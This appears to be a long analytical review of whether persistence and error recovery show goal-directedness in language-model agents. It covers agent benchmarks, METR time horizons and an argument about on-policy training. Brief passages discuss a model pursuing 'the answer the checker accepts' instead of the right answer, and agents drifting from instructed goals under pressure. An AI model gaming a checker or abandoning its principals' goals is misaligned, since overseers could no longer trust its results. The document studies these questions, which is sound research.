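- If it needs two independent restoring forces, one can put a magnet under a steel bob.
- If the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the way the system is built, the marble qualifies too, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance.

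Making a pendulum more complicated never seems to give it a goal. Bedau concludes that it has no goal because its return to rest has no value for anyone. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's return to rest would be part of a goal-directed system, since it would benefit the animal.

Bedau's account fits living things well but has an odd result for machines. A robot might go on stacking stones in an abandoned quarry, finding new stones when the old ones run out and rebuilding the stack after every storm. Nobody benefits, yet it is hard to deny that the robot is trying to build a stack. For a model that corrects its answers, the account would place the goal in the larger system of people who use the model.

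Flint instead accepts the ball as a case of optimisation. A robot guarding the ball can lift it over a barrier and gravity cannot, but this is a difference of degree. The cases that worry critics, in which no agent is apparent, then fall at the low end of the scale. *Defining optimization* similarly concedes that simple attractors satisfy most definitions, but adds that people care about optimisation because it is in some way unusual or impressive. The drawback is that "is it goal-directed?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer.

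Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the ball without relying on value or degree. It would also exclude the stone-stacking robot if the robot followed fixed rules and could not learn that its actions had new effects. A reader who finds that too strict can include the robot's designers in the system, but then the goal may belong to the designers.

### Agents that fail or give up

The opposite objection is that the criteria exclude agents who plainly have goals. Someone may search the house all day for keys that are in the car, and a patient with a damaged cerebellum may want water but spill it. Defenders usually reply that the criteria describe a disposition that holds "within limits", and that a single failure may lie outside those limits. This reply is fair, but it weakens the test because a defender can always say that a failure fell outside the limits.

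Giving up is harder, because a sensible agent often should. Suppose a server is either out of order for good or overloaded, with equal probability, and an overloaded server answers half of all requests. After k failures, the chance that the next request succeeds is

0.5 / (1 + 2^k)

which is 25% at the start, then 16.7%, 10%, 5.6%, 2.9% and 1.5%. Let each request cost 1. If success is worth 8, a request pays only while its chance exceeds 12.5%, so the agent should stop after two failures. If success is worth 50, the threshold is 2% and the agent should stop after five. The program that retries forever outlasts the agent in both cases, but that is no sign of a stronger goal.

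A better criterion is whether effort changes with the stakes and the chances of success. Stout (1991) argues in *The Teleological Explanation of Action* that an action results from a process that adapts its results to whatever it is rational to do in practice. Such a process stops when further effort is pointless. Kenton and colleagues' approach has the same consequence, since an agent that weighs the effects of its actions has no reason to continue once those actions have no effect.

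### Who chooses the goal?

*Defining optimization* notes that an observer can describe the outcome of any sequence of events as its goal, though it does not consider this a serious problem. For example, one could say that the model that answered 45 was aiming at 45 all along.

Some defenders accept that having a goal depends partly on observers, because a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. Bedau rejects this because undiscovered animals have goals that interest nobody, and because caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

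A better reply is to disturb the model's working. If 45 were the target, the model should return to 45 after someone changes its working to give 55. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for separating ends from means. In the mouse example, they cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

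The procedure still depends on the observer to choose the variables, and it may miss a goal that is not among them. The proof that it finds the right goals also assumes that agents always choose what is best for them, which real animals and models do not. No test can distinguish goals that lead to the same behavior in every situation tested. For example, "give the right answer" and "give the answer that the checker accepts" differ only where the checker is wrong, so an experimenter has to include problems that the checker gets wrong to find out which goal a model pursues.

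### Necessary, sufficient or evidence?

Recovery isn't necessary for having a goal. The snake can't correct its strike, and a person may lack the strength or knowledge to overcome an obstacle. A weaker and more plausible condition is that something about the goal must affect what the system does at some point. Otherwise, it would be odd to say that the system acted for the goal. Failure to recover is therefore weak evidence against a goal unless the experimenter has shown that the system knows another route and can take it.

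Recovery is also not sufficient for having a goal, unless we accept that the ball in the bowl has one. Even complicated and useful recovery can come from a table of corrections that someone else wrote. Adding Kenton and colleagues' condition rules out both cases, but it changes the question from how a system behaves after a disturbance to how it would behave if its actions had different effects.

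Recovery is stronger evidence of a goal when rival explanations are less likely to produce it. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a goal-directed model and a lookup table would each recover from 90% of familiar errors. Recovering from one such error is then no evidence for either explanation. If the goal-directed model would recover from 60% of unforeseen disturbances and the table from 5%, a single such recovery multiplies the odds in favour of a goal by twelve. The most informative tests therefore use disturbances that the training data did not cover and the designer did not anticipate, that close the usual route, and that change what the model's actions achieve.

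## How persistence and recovery are measured in language-model agents

Agents act through tools, so a test can block an agent's usual route to its goal, which a mathematics problem alone cannot do. A researcher can make a tool fail, undo finished work or send messages that steer the agent towards another goal. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 describes persistence in agents that acted on real systems.

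An agent that stops after a setback may be unable to continue, or it may be able to continue but not do so. Only the second case counts against its goal-directedness. Researchers sometimes call the second case unwillingness, without implying anything about feelings. An agent's task completion rate doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a good test has to separate them.

### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

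Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built this separation into their score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (possible result − random result)

The possible result is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its measured abilities. Suppose that two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, that a model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm, and that it builds one of 16 cm. Its score is 0.5. (These heights are invented.)

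In the simplest task, the model had to pick two blocks from a set of three to five to build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. The researchers tested its measuring separately by asking it for the height of a single block. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each built from the two blocks that seemed tallest given the same measurement errors. A model that measures badly can therefore still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

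Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

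In another task, the environment replaced about one action in five with a random one and added irrelevant Wikipedia text to about one status message in five. No model solved this task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built as well within the larger task as when building was all they had to do. GPT-4o scored lower because it built almost perfectly in isolation but no better than the others in the larger task.

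Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly. A model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower fell at a height fixed in advance. The model then read a message saying that strong winds had knocked the tower down and that it could stop or start over. One GPT-4 model lost its tower at five blocks and stopped, reasoning that the wind might make the task infeasible. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15. Models that rebuilt more tended to score higher on the main tasks, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern.

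Stopping is weaker evidence of unwillingness here than it looks. A model that has stacked five blocks can stack five again, but it has no information about whether the wind will return, and the message says that building is very difficult. Giving up may therefore be reasonable, as it may be when a server keeps failing. The main score avoids this problem and separates unwillingness from inability better than any of the other measures below.

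The measure assumes that a model keeps its abilities when it has more to do. The researchers checked this by guiding the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so the length of the text can't fully explain the shortfall. But with this guidance, the models didn't have to keep track of the plan themselves. A model that lost its place in a larger plan would still be scored as unwilling.

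### Closing one route and leaving another open

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether an agent is pursuing a goal or repeating an action. The benchmark has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. The agent searches for suitable functions, writes code that calls them and reads the output. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions, usually one direct call and one chain of calls.

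In the test condition, the environment disables the first suitable function the agent tries and returns a plain message that it is unavailable and that the agent should try another. The alternative always remains available. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All functions work | First route fails | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 | 42% |
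| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 | 45% |

Larger models in the same family usually answered more questions, but they were no more resistant to the failure.

Much of the difficulty was in finding the other route. In 53% to 66% of failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, with no search, the failure lowered its accuracy only slightly. This suggests that Qwen tries another route when it can see one. In another 12% to 26% of failed runs, the right function appeared but the agent never used it, which could be due to inability or unwillingness.

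The design only partly separates the effect of meeting a failure from the difficulty of the second route. It guarantees that a solution exists, but not that the model could have found it under ordinary conditions. A third condition could tell them apart by removing the first route from the start, so that the agent never meets a failure. If accuracy were just as low in that condition, the second route would be harder for the model, whereas higher accuracy would show that meeting the failure lowers performance.

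Wang and colleagues also made the questions impossible by removing every correct function. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 often continued until it ran out of turns. By turn count, Qwen was the more persistent model, but on solvable questions it lost slightly more of its accuracy when the first route failed. Correct runs also took fewer turns than incorrect ones. Counting turns is therefore a poor way to measure persistence towards a goal.

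### Wrong moves that fit a mistaken map

An agent can also fail while pursuing its goal because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this by examining the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid written as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

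The researchers first rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, and none of these changes significantly affected how well the agent moved. When a locked door blocked the path, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

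They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues call this figure "recovery", but it doesn't measure recovery from errors. They take it as a sign that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

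This is a different way to separate inability from unwillingness, but it is uncertain so far. The errors in the reconstructed map may come from the probe rather than the model. The real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed one did: averaged over grid sizes, 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one. With only four directions to choose from, some wrong moves will also fit a wrong map by chance. Changing the model's activity at a single layer, at the positions the probe had read, did not change its moves, so there is no evidence yet that the model uses what the probe finds.

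The main experiment also left little room for recovery in the ordinary sense, because it ended each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. If that path has 10 steps, the agent gets 15. Each step in the wrong direction uses up two of the five extra steps, one to take it and one to undo it, so the agent can take at most two wrong steps and still reach the goal. The limit was meant to filter out runs in which the agent moved back and forth, but it also ended runs in which the agent would have recovered later.

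### Returning to a goal after a long detour

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) used a competing goal to pull an agent off course. The agent manages a simulated investment fund and has a goal in its instructions, such as keeping the emissions of the companies in its portfolio low. The researchers measured drift by comparing its purchases with those from a run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal in the run without pressure and 60% in the test, the drift score is 0.2.

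In one setting, the agent received emails and news articles that favored the opposite goal. When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores of 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal and 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. Instructions to pursue only the stated goal and ignore the other reduced drift sharply. The drift under the simpler instructions may not show weak persistence, because some of the emails came from the fund's own stakeholders, and an employee with the same instructions might reasonably take those emails into account.

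The other setting is closer to a test of recovery. The agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal, then switch back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even when that phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it sold almost all, but not all, of the shares it should have sold. The other models also failed more by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

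Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the history that the agent saw:

- Filler text of the same length in place of the detour mostly caused much less drift, so distance from the instructions explains little.
- When meaningless strings replaced the agent's own earlier replies, drift rose with the number of such replies.
- GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Claude drifted more when it continued GPT-4o mini's.

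They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in running-total tasks, where past errors made new ones more likely. However, most of the individual differences and correlations behind the last two results were not statistically significant.

Comparison with an undisturbed run shows that the agent can pick suitable shares, which controls for one kind of inability. It doesn't control for the agent failing to notice that the detour is over, which it had to use a tool to find out. When the researchers asked the agents for their goal at the end, GPT-4o mini named one that conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of runs. This looks more like losing a goal than declining to pursue it, and neither "unable" nor "unwilling" describes it well.

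### A constant rate of failure

Agents' success on tasks of different lengths might offer indirect evidence about recovery. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, times people on a set of software and research tasks and then gives the tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

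S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon.

Ord took the rough fit of this model as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The shape of the curve doesn't show that agents recover poorly. Success declines exponentially whenever the rate of unrepaired mistakes is constant, even if that rate is low, as in LeCun's formula for long texts.

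If an agent makes one mistake every 50 minutes and repairs none, its half-life is about 35 minutes. If it repairs nine out of ten, its half-life is almost six hours. The rate of unrepaired mistakes is constant in both cases, so better recovery would lengthen the half-life without changing the shape of the survival curve. Measuring recovery therefore requires counting mistakes and repairs in the agent's runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) begins to do this by examining 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and 32 runs by a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating failed actions.

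### Claude Opus 4.5 and the 80% horizon

On its original set of tasks, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A constant rate would predict about 93 minutes. It came much closer for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported 50% horizon | 59 min | 289 min |
| 80% horizon, if the failure rate is constant | 19 min | 93 min |
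| 80% horizon, if it declines (k = 0.6) | 9 min | 44 min |
| Reported 80% horizon | 15 min | 27 min |

The third row comes from a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution, whose parameter k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. Gus Hamilton fitted this model to METR's data and found that k was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. In response, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He was still puzzled that Opus 4.5 had an unusual gap between its two horizons even though its estimated k was similar to that of other agents.

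A falling rate would be good news about recovery if it meant that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a task. But the same curve can arise when some tasks are simply harder per minute than others, as Ord had noted in 2025. Suppose that the rate is constant within every task, with a half-life of 10 hours in 70% of tasks and 20 minutes in the other 30%. The agent would then succeed in

0.7 × 2^(−27/600) + 0.3 × 2^(−27/20) = 80%

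of 27-minute tasks and in 50% of 289-minute tasks, which matches both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths and have almost all failed at long ones, so the overall rate seems to fall although it falls within no task.

METR's method adds another problem. Both horizons are read off a single fitted curve,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success declines. METR did not observe an 80% success rate at 27 minutes. Every task affects the fit, so failures on very short tasks, for whatever reason, can flatten the curve and pull the 80% horizon down. The choice of curve matters too. Ord reports that METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, yet Hamilton's puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length.

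Testing one kind of task at several lengths removes much of the variation in difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric decline, which corresponds to a constant chance of failure at each step. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some length and then dropping sharply. The kind of task affected the decline nearly as much as the model did.

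### Running the same task twice

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives a general proof of the point about mixed difficulty. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is about one eleventh.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, two independent runs of t minutes are as likely to both succeed as one run of 2t minutes at the same difficulty. This holds for every task, so it also holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at all lengths. The length at which two runs both succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon. If it is more than half, the rate rises within tasks, and if it is less, the rate falls.

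Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. The evidence pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models on the original tasks, including Opus 4.5. This result is less secure on METR's newer set of tasks, where it held for three of the five strong models that allowed the most careful comparison, and for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

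A rising rate would fit compounding errors, but it would also appear if longer tasks were harder in ways that the time humans take doesn't capture. Zhao notes that METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because each task has only one length. He suggests running the same task to several different points and planting errors along the way, which would measure recovery directly.

### No comparison of training methods

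None of these studies compares an imitation-trained and an RL-trained version of the same model. Arghal and colleagues tested a single model, and the others compared finished models that differ in size, data and several stages of training, so the differences between agents can't be attributed to practice on their own outputs. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models but left them out because the models often invented the environment's replies. Wang and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of reasoning models, partly because of the cost.

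*Hell or High Water* could supply the missing comparison, because a program can check its answers and control which route fails. The three students in Qwen3's own comparison would again be good candidates. Each would answer the questions twice, once with the first route missing from the start and once with that route failing partway through. The difference between the two results would show how much the failure itself lowers each student's score, apart from how well the student can use the second route.

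## The argument that only on-policy training yields recovery, premise by premise

Without a direct comparison of training methods, the claim that agency requires on-policy training rests largely on an argument with four premises:

1. A student running alone reaches prefixes that are absent from its teacher's traces.
2. Its training does not settle what it does there.
3. Only training on its own outputs supplies such prefixes.
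4. Persistence and recovery are what make behaviour goal-directed.

Therefore, only on-policy training makes a goal-directed model.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Behaviour that training leaves open may still turn out right, so premise 2 has to become the stronger claim that a student won't reliably recover from a kind of prefix on which it has not trained. Premise 4 has to say that a goal-directed model must be able to recover, because a model could otherwise have a goal without this ability. The argument is then a chain in which each arrow means "requires":

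goal-directed → able to recover → trained on the prefixes where it goes wrong → trained on its own outputs

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. Even if every premise is true, on-policy training is only necessary for recovery and may not be enough.

### How new are the student's prefixes?

Taken literally, premise 1 is almost always true. If a trace could continue in two equally good ways at every 20th token, a 6,000-token trace would have 2³⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁹⁰, and DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning samples would contain almost none of them. But the teacher's next correct solution would also be missing from its old traces, and nobody expects that to cause trouble. The argument works only if the new prefixes differ in kind from those in the traces, for example by containing a multiplication error when every trace multiplies correctly.

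*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) studies a search model that looks for several passages that together answer a question. Each passage it finds becomes part of its next query, so a wrong passage stays in every later query. A model trained only on correct histories never sees such queries during training. The paper proposes a form of DAgger that needs no separate expert, because the known set of correct passages provides a label for every query the model reaches.

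If the conditions of Foster and colleagues' theorem hold, such mistakes should be rare in a language model. Traces like R1's also contain some mistakes. Premise 1 is therefore most likely to hold for a student much smaller than its teacher, and for mistakes the teacher doesn't make.

### Perfect training that still leaves behaviour open

A proof in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports premise 2. A diffusion language model starts with every token hidden and fills in the text over several steps. In the proof, the only valid texts are all a's or all b's, with equal probability, and the model fills them in over two steps. Training hides some tokens of these texts, so the student never sees both letters in the same text. It learns the cases it does see perfectly, with zero loss.

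When the student generates a text, it starts with no letters and gives a and b equal probability at each position. In the first step, it fills in about half of the positions, choosing each letter independently. With 20 positions, the filled-in letters are all the same in about 0.6% of runs. In almost all the others, the text contains a mixture of a and b that never appeared in training, so the loss does not constrain what the student does next.

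A model that writes one token at a time would avoid this trap, since after writing an a it would continue with a's. Zero loss on the teacher's text would still be compatible with any behaviour elsewhere. However, a real network uses the same parameters for familiar and unfamiliar prefixes, so what it learns from familiar prefixes affects what it does with unfamiliar ones. Partly trained versions of OLMo-2 could already correct some planted errors before any practice on their own attempts. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect the student to go wrong, beyond the fact that zero loss allows it.

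### Taking one's own guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives such a reason. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings of the expert, in which the opened box always contains the prize, but it never sees what the expert knew.

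The model now has to choose for itself. It opens either box with probability 1/2, which is reasonable. But once it has chosen box 1, it predicts a prize there with certainty, because its choice looks like the expert's. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an action that carries no information about where the prize is. In the notation of causal inference, where do(…) marks an intervention,

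P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call it a delusion when a model applies the first answer to its own choice, because the model is then treating its own action as evidence about the world.

A second example shows how delusions can prevent recovery. A player chooses repeatedly among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and picks it with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose a model mistakes its own choice for the expert's. Before seeing the result, it multiplies by six the odds that the chosen arm is the best rather than any one other arm. The table shows the total change in these odds after one choice and its result.

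| Result of the choice | Choice treated as evidence | Choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | × 18 | × 3 |
| No payout | × 2 | × 1/3 |

The deluded model becomes more confident in an arm even when the arm gives no reward. In the three 20-round runs that Ortega and colleagues show for each method, the deluded model settled on a wrong arm in two, while the model that treated its choices as interventions settled on the best arm in all three.

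More demonstrations don't fix this, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's knowledge still shaped all of them. The problem DAgger was designed to solve, by contrast, shrinks as the student gets better at copying. The proposed remedy still resembles DAgger. The model acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what it would have done, and the loss applies to the expert's choice. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) similarly reports that on-policy learners with access to their history could handle hidden information, while off-policy learners tended to "latch" onto their own earlier actions.

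This strongly supports premises 2 and 3 whenever the teacher knows something that the student can't see. In the egg problem, however, the question contains everything needed to find the product. Ortega and colleagues state that delusions disappear if nothing is hidden, and have little effect if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A student too weak to multiply 7 by 12 may be in a similar position to one that lacks information, since it guesses where its teacher calculated. This extension of their argument is plausible, but they did not prove it.

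A model might also avoid delusions by recognising its own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model read its own and four other models' answers to the same 20 questions. Its next-token predictions were most certain on its own answers. The version without chat training showed no such difference. In OLMo-3, the difference appeared after SFT, but only for text in the assistant's turn. It spread to other text after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and grew after RL. G. and Lindsey class the first two stages as off-policy, so a model can apparently learn to recognise its own text without on-policy training.

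Recognition alone does not remove the delusion. A model that becomes more certain when it reads its own words may be treating them as stronger evidence, which would make it less likely to abandon a wrong guess. The study didn't test whether the models corrected mistakes.

### Copying someone who has a goal

An argument that imitation should produce sensible behaviour in new situations comes from an online discussion of the essay series that includes Rohin Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). In the preceding essay, on whether humans will build goal-directed agents, Shah had offered imitation learning as a way to build an agent that is not goal-directed. A reader objected that this depends on whom the agent imitates. To predict what a goal-directed agent would do in a situation absent from the training data, an imitator seemingly has to perform the same sort of computation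 as that agent.

If a teacher corrects 74 because it is trying to find the number of eggs left, a student that predicts the teacher's corrections after many unfamiliar mistakes would need something that functions like that goal. But this objection only covers what a student must have learned if it generalises well, and under premise 2 it may not. Shah himself remarked that current imitation methods would extrapolate differently from the human. Faced with a new kind of resource, the imitator might acquire it, ignore it or destroy it.

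*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* takes a position between the two, arguing that a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions should learn roughly, but probably not exactly, the planning behind the decisions it copies. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, and the imitator may learn to plan without that limit. The post also lists reasons for doubt, including that the person may have had information the imitator lacks, which is the condition for Ortega's delusions. On this view, a copying student could pursue a goal and recover from setbacks, but its goal might differ from its teacher's.

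### Substitutes for the student's own text

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition if "such prefixes" means the exact texts that the student writes. But the argument works only if no other texts are an adequate substitute. Wei and Kim's maze student learned to retreat from dead ends by copying an RL-trained teacher's detours, so the premise fails at least where student and teacher go wrong in the same places.

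Two experiments on other tasks suggest that substitutes for a model's own answers are often worse. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on answers from another model, aya-3B, produced gains of at most 1.7 points over the starting model, often close to zero, whereas training on EuroLLM's own answers helped in 10 of 14 settings. Low-quality data is an unlikely explanation, because aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers.

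*Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) converted ordinary language models into diffusion models. Training the student on its own texts instead of the teacher's consistently improved results at 4 and 8 billion parameters, although the teacher's predictions remained the training target. Another comparison is less favourable to premise 3, because hiding random tokens in the student's texts worked about as well as using the half-finished texts the student had produced while generating them. Training on the exact states the student would later meet therefore added little. Both papers measured task performance, so neither shows whether the students recovered from errors more often.

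### When checking is easier than producing

RL may also beat offline training for reasons unrelated to recovery. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Offline training fits the model directly to these preferences. Online training first fits a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the model on its own answers using those scores. The scores add no information about what people prefer, because the reward model is fitted to the same preferences. The paper proves that the two methods reach the same solution if training is perfect and the reward model and the model being trained can represent the same set of functions.

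In practice, online training did better. The task was to summarise texts, and both methods used the same starting model, preference data and training algorithm. In online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether training used all or only part of the data.

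Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple judge can be learned from fewer examples, and online training then has to search only the policies that are best according to some simple judge, while offline training has to search all policies. As evidence that judging is easier here, a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked summaries almost as well as a reward model of the writing model's size.

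Two experiments tested the explanation by removing the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. When summaries were two words long, online training gained only about one percentage point. Online training gained nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary. To predict that score, a reward model has to encode the human summary, and a model that encodes it can also generate it.

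The two-word result is ambiguous, because such short summaries also leave little room for errors to compound. The ROUGE-L result is more informative, because that experiment changed the score and practice on the model's own text no longer helped. This suggests that such practice is useful mainly for turning an easy check into better writing. Swamy and colleagues point out that one could in theory calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy. For long texts, there are too many possibilities for this to be practical.

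They also doubt the usual claim that online training teaches language models to recover, since an ordinary model can't backtrack. This doubt is weaker for reasoning models, which can correct themselves in later text. Their claim about information also doesn't fully apply to RL with an exact answer check, because checking each new attempt can add a fact that the teacher's traces did not contain. But the results do weaken an inference that readers might draw from premise 3. If an RL-trained model outperforms one trained to copy the teacher, the reason may be that answers were easy to check, not that the model practised on prefixes it would otherwise never have seen.

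### Whose goal is it?

The argument needs premise 4 to say that having a goal requires being able to recover from mistakes. The snake that can't correct its strike is a counterexample, since it still has a goal. A defender can restrict the premise to long tasks, where some mistakes are almost certain and a model that never recovers will seldom achieve any goal.

Shah raised a different difficulty in the forum exchange. Suppose an assistant pursues goal X because its user does, and switches to Y when the user switches. It then seems directed at "whatever the user wants" more than at X, even if it recovers from every setback. In answer to the reader's question, Shah clarified that this concerned a system that keeps learning from the user, and agreed that a network trained while the user pursued X would probably keep pursuing X. R1's students are no longer being trained, so on this account they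 could be goal-directed without practice on their own outputs, provided that copying had given them the relevant computation.

### Three readings of "only"

The word "only" in the conclusion can mean three things, each stronger than the one before:

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Recovery must first arise in some model's on-policy training, after which other models can copy it | A model that recovers although neither it nor any model whose text it learned from trained on its own outputs |
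| Student | The student itself must train on its own outputs | A student that recovers from its own errors after training only on text by others |
| Reward | A reward must drive the student's training on its own outputs | A student that recovers without such a reward, for instance after practice with a teacher's corrections |

Refuting the origin reading would refute all three readings, but refuting the reward reading might not refute the other two. The first three premises concern the student's own prefixes, so they support the student reading. They give no reason to think a reward is necessary, since a teacher can provide corrections on the same prefixes.

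The origin reading is the hardest to test. Models trained only on general text could serve as test cases, but web text may include the output of RL-trained models. It also includes corrections by people, who learned to correct themselves by practising. If human practice counts as on-policy training, almost no model trained on ordinary text could refute this reading. A cleaner test would train a model only on program-generated text, including the corrections, as Ye and colleagues did, and then measure how often the model recovers from its own errors.

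A test of the student reading should begin with a base model, because many chat models have already trained on their own outputs. After the student has learned to imitate its teacher, the experimenter should measure how often it recovers from natural errors, not just from inserted distractions as in Li and Goyal's test. The experimenter should also decide in advance what counts as recovery, for example a correct answer in at least half of the continuations. Without a threshold, the result could be ambiguous, because one success in a thousand would refute the claim that only on-policy training yields any recovery, but not the claim that only on-policy training yields reliable recovery.

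To test the reading that recovery requires rewards, the student would practise on its own text and learn from an expert's corrections, with no score for its answers. If the student learned to recover from its mistakes, a defender of this reading could reply that the expert had itself learned from rewards. Using four-digit multiplication as the task would avoid this objection, because an ordinary program could replace the expert and supply the right next step after any mistake.
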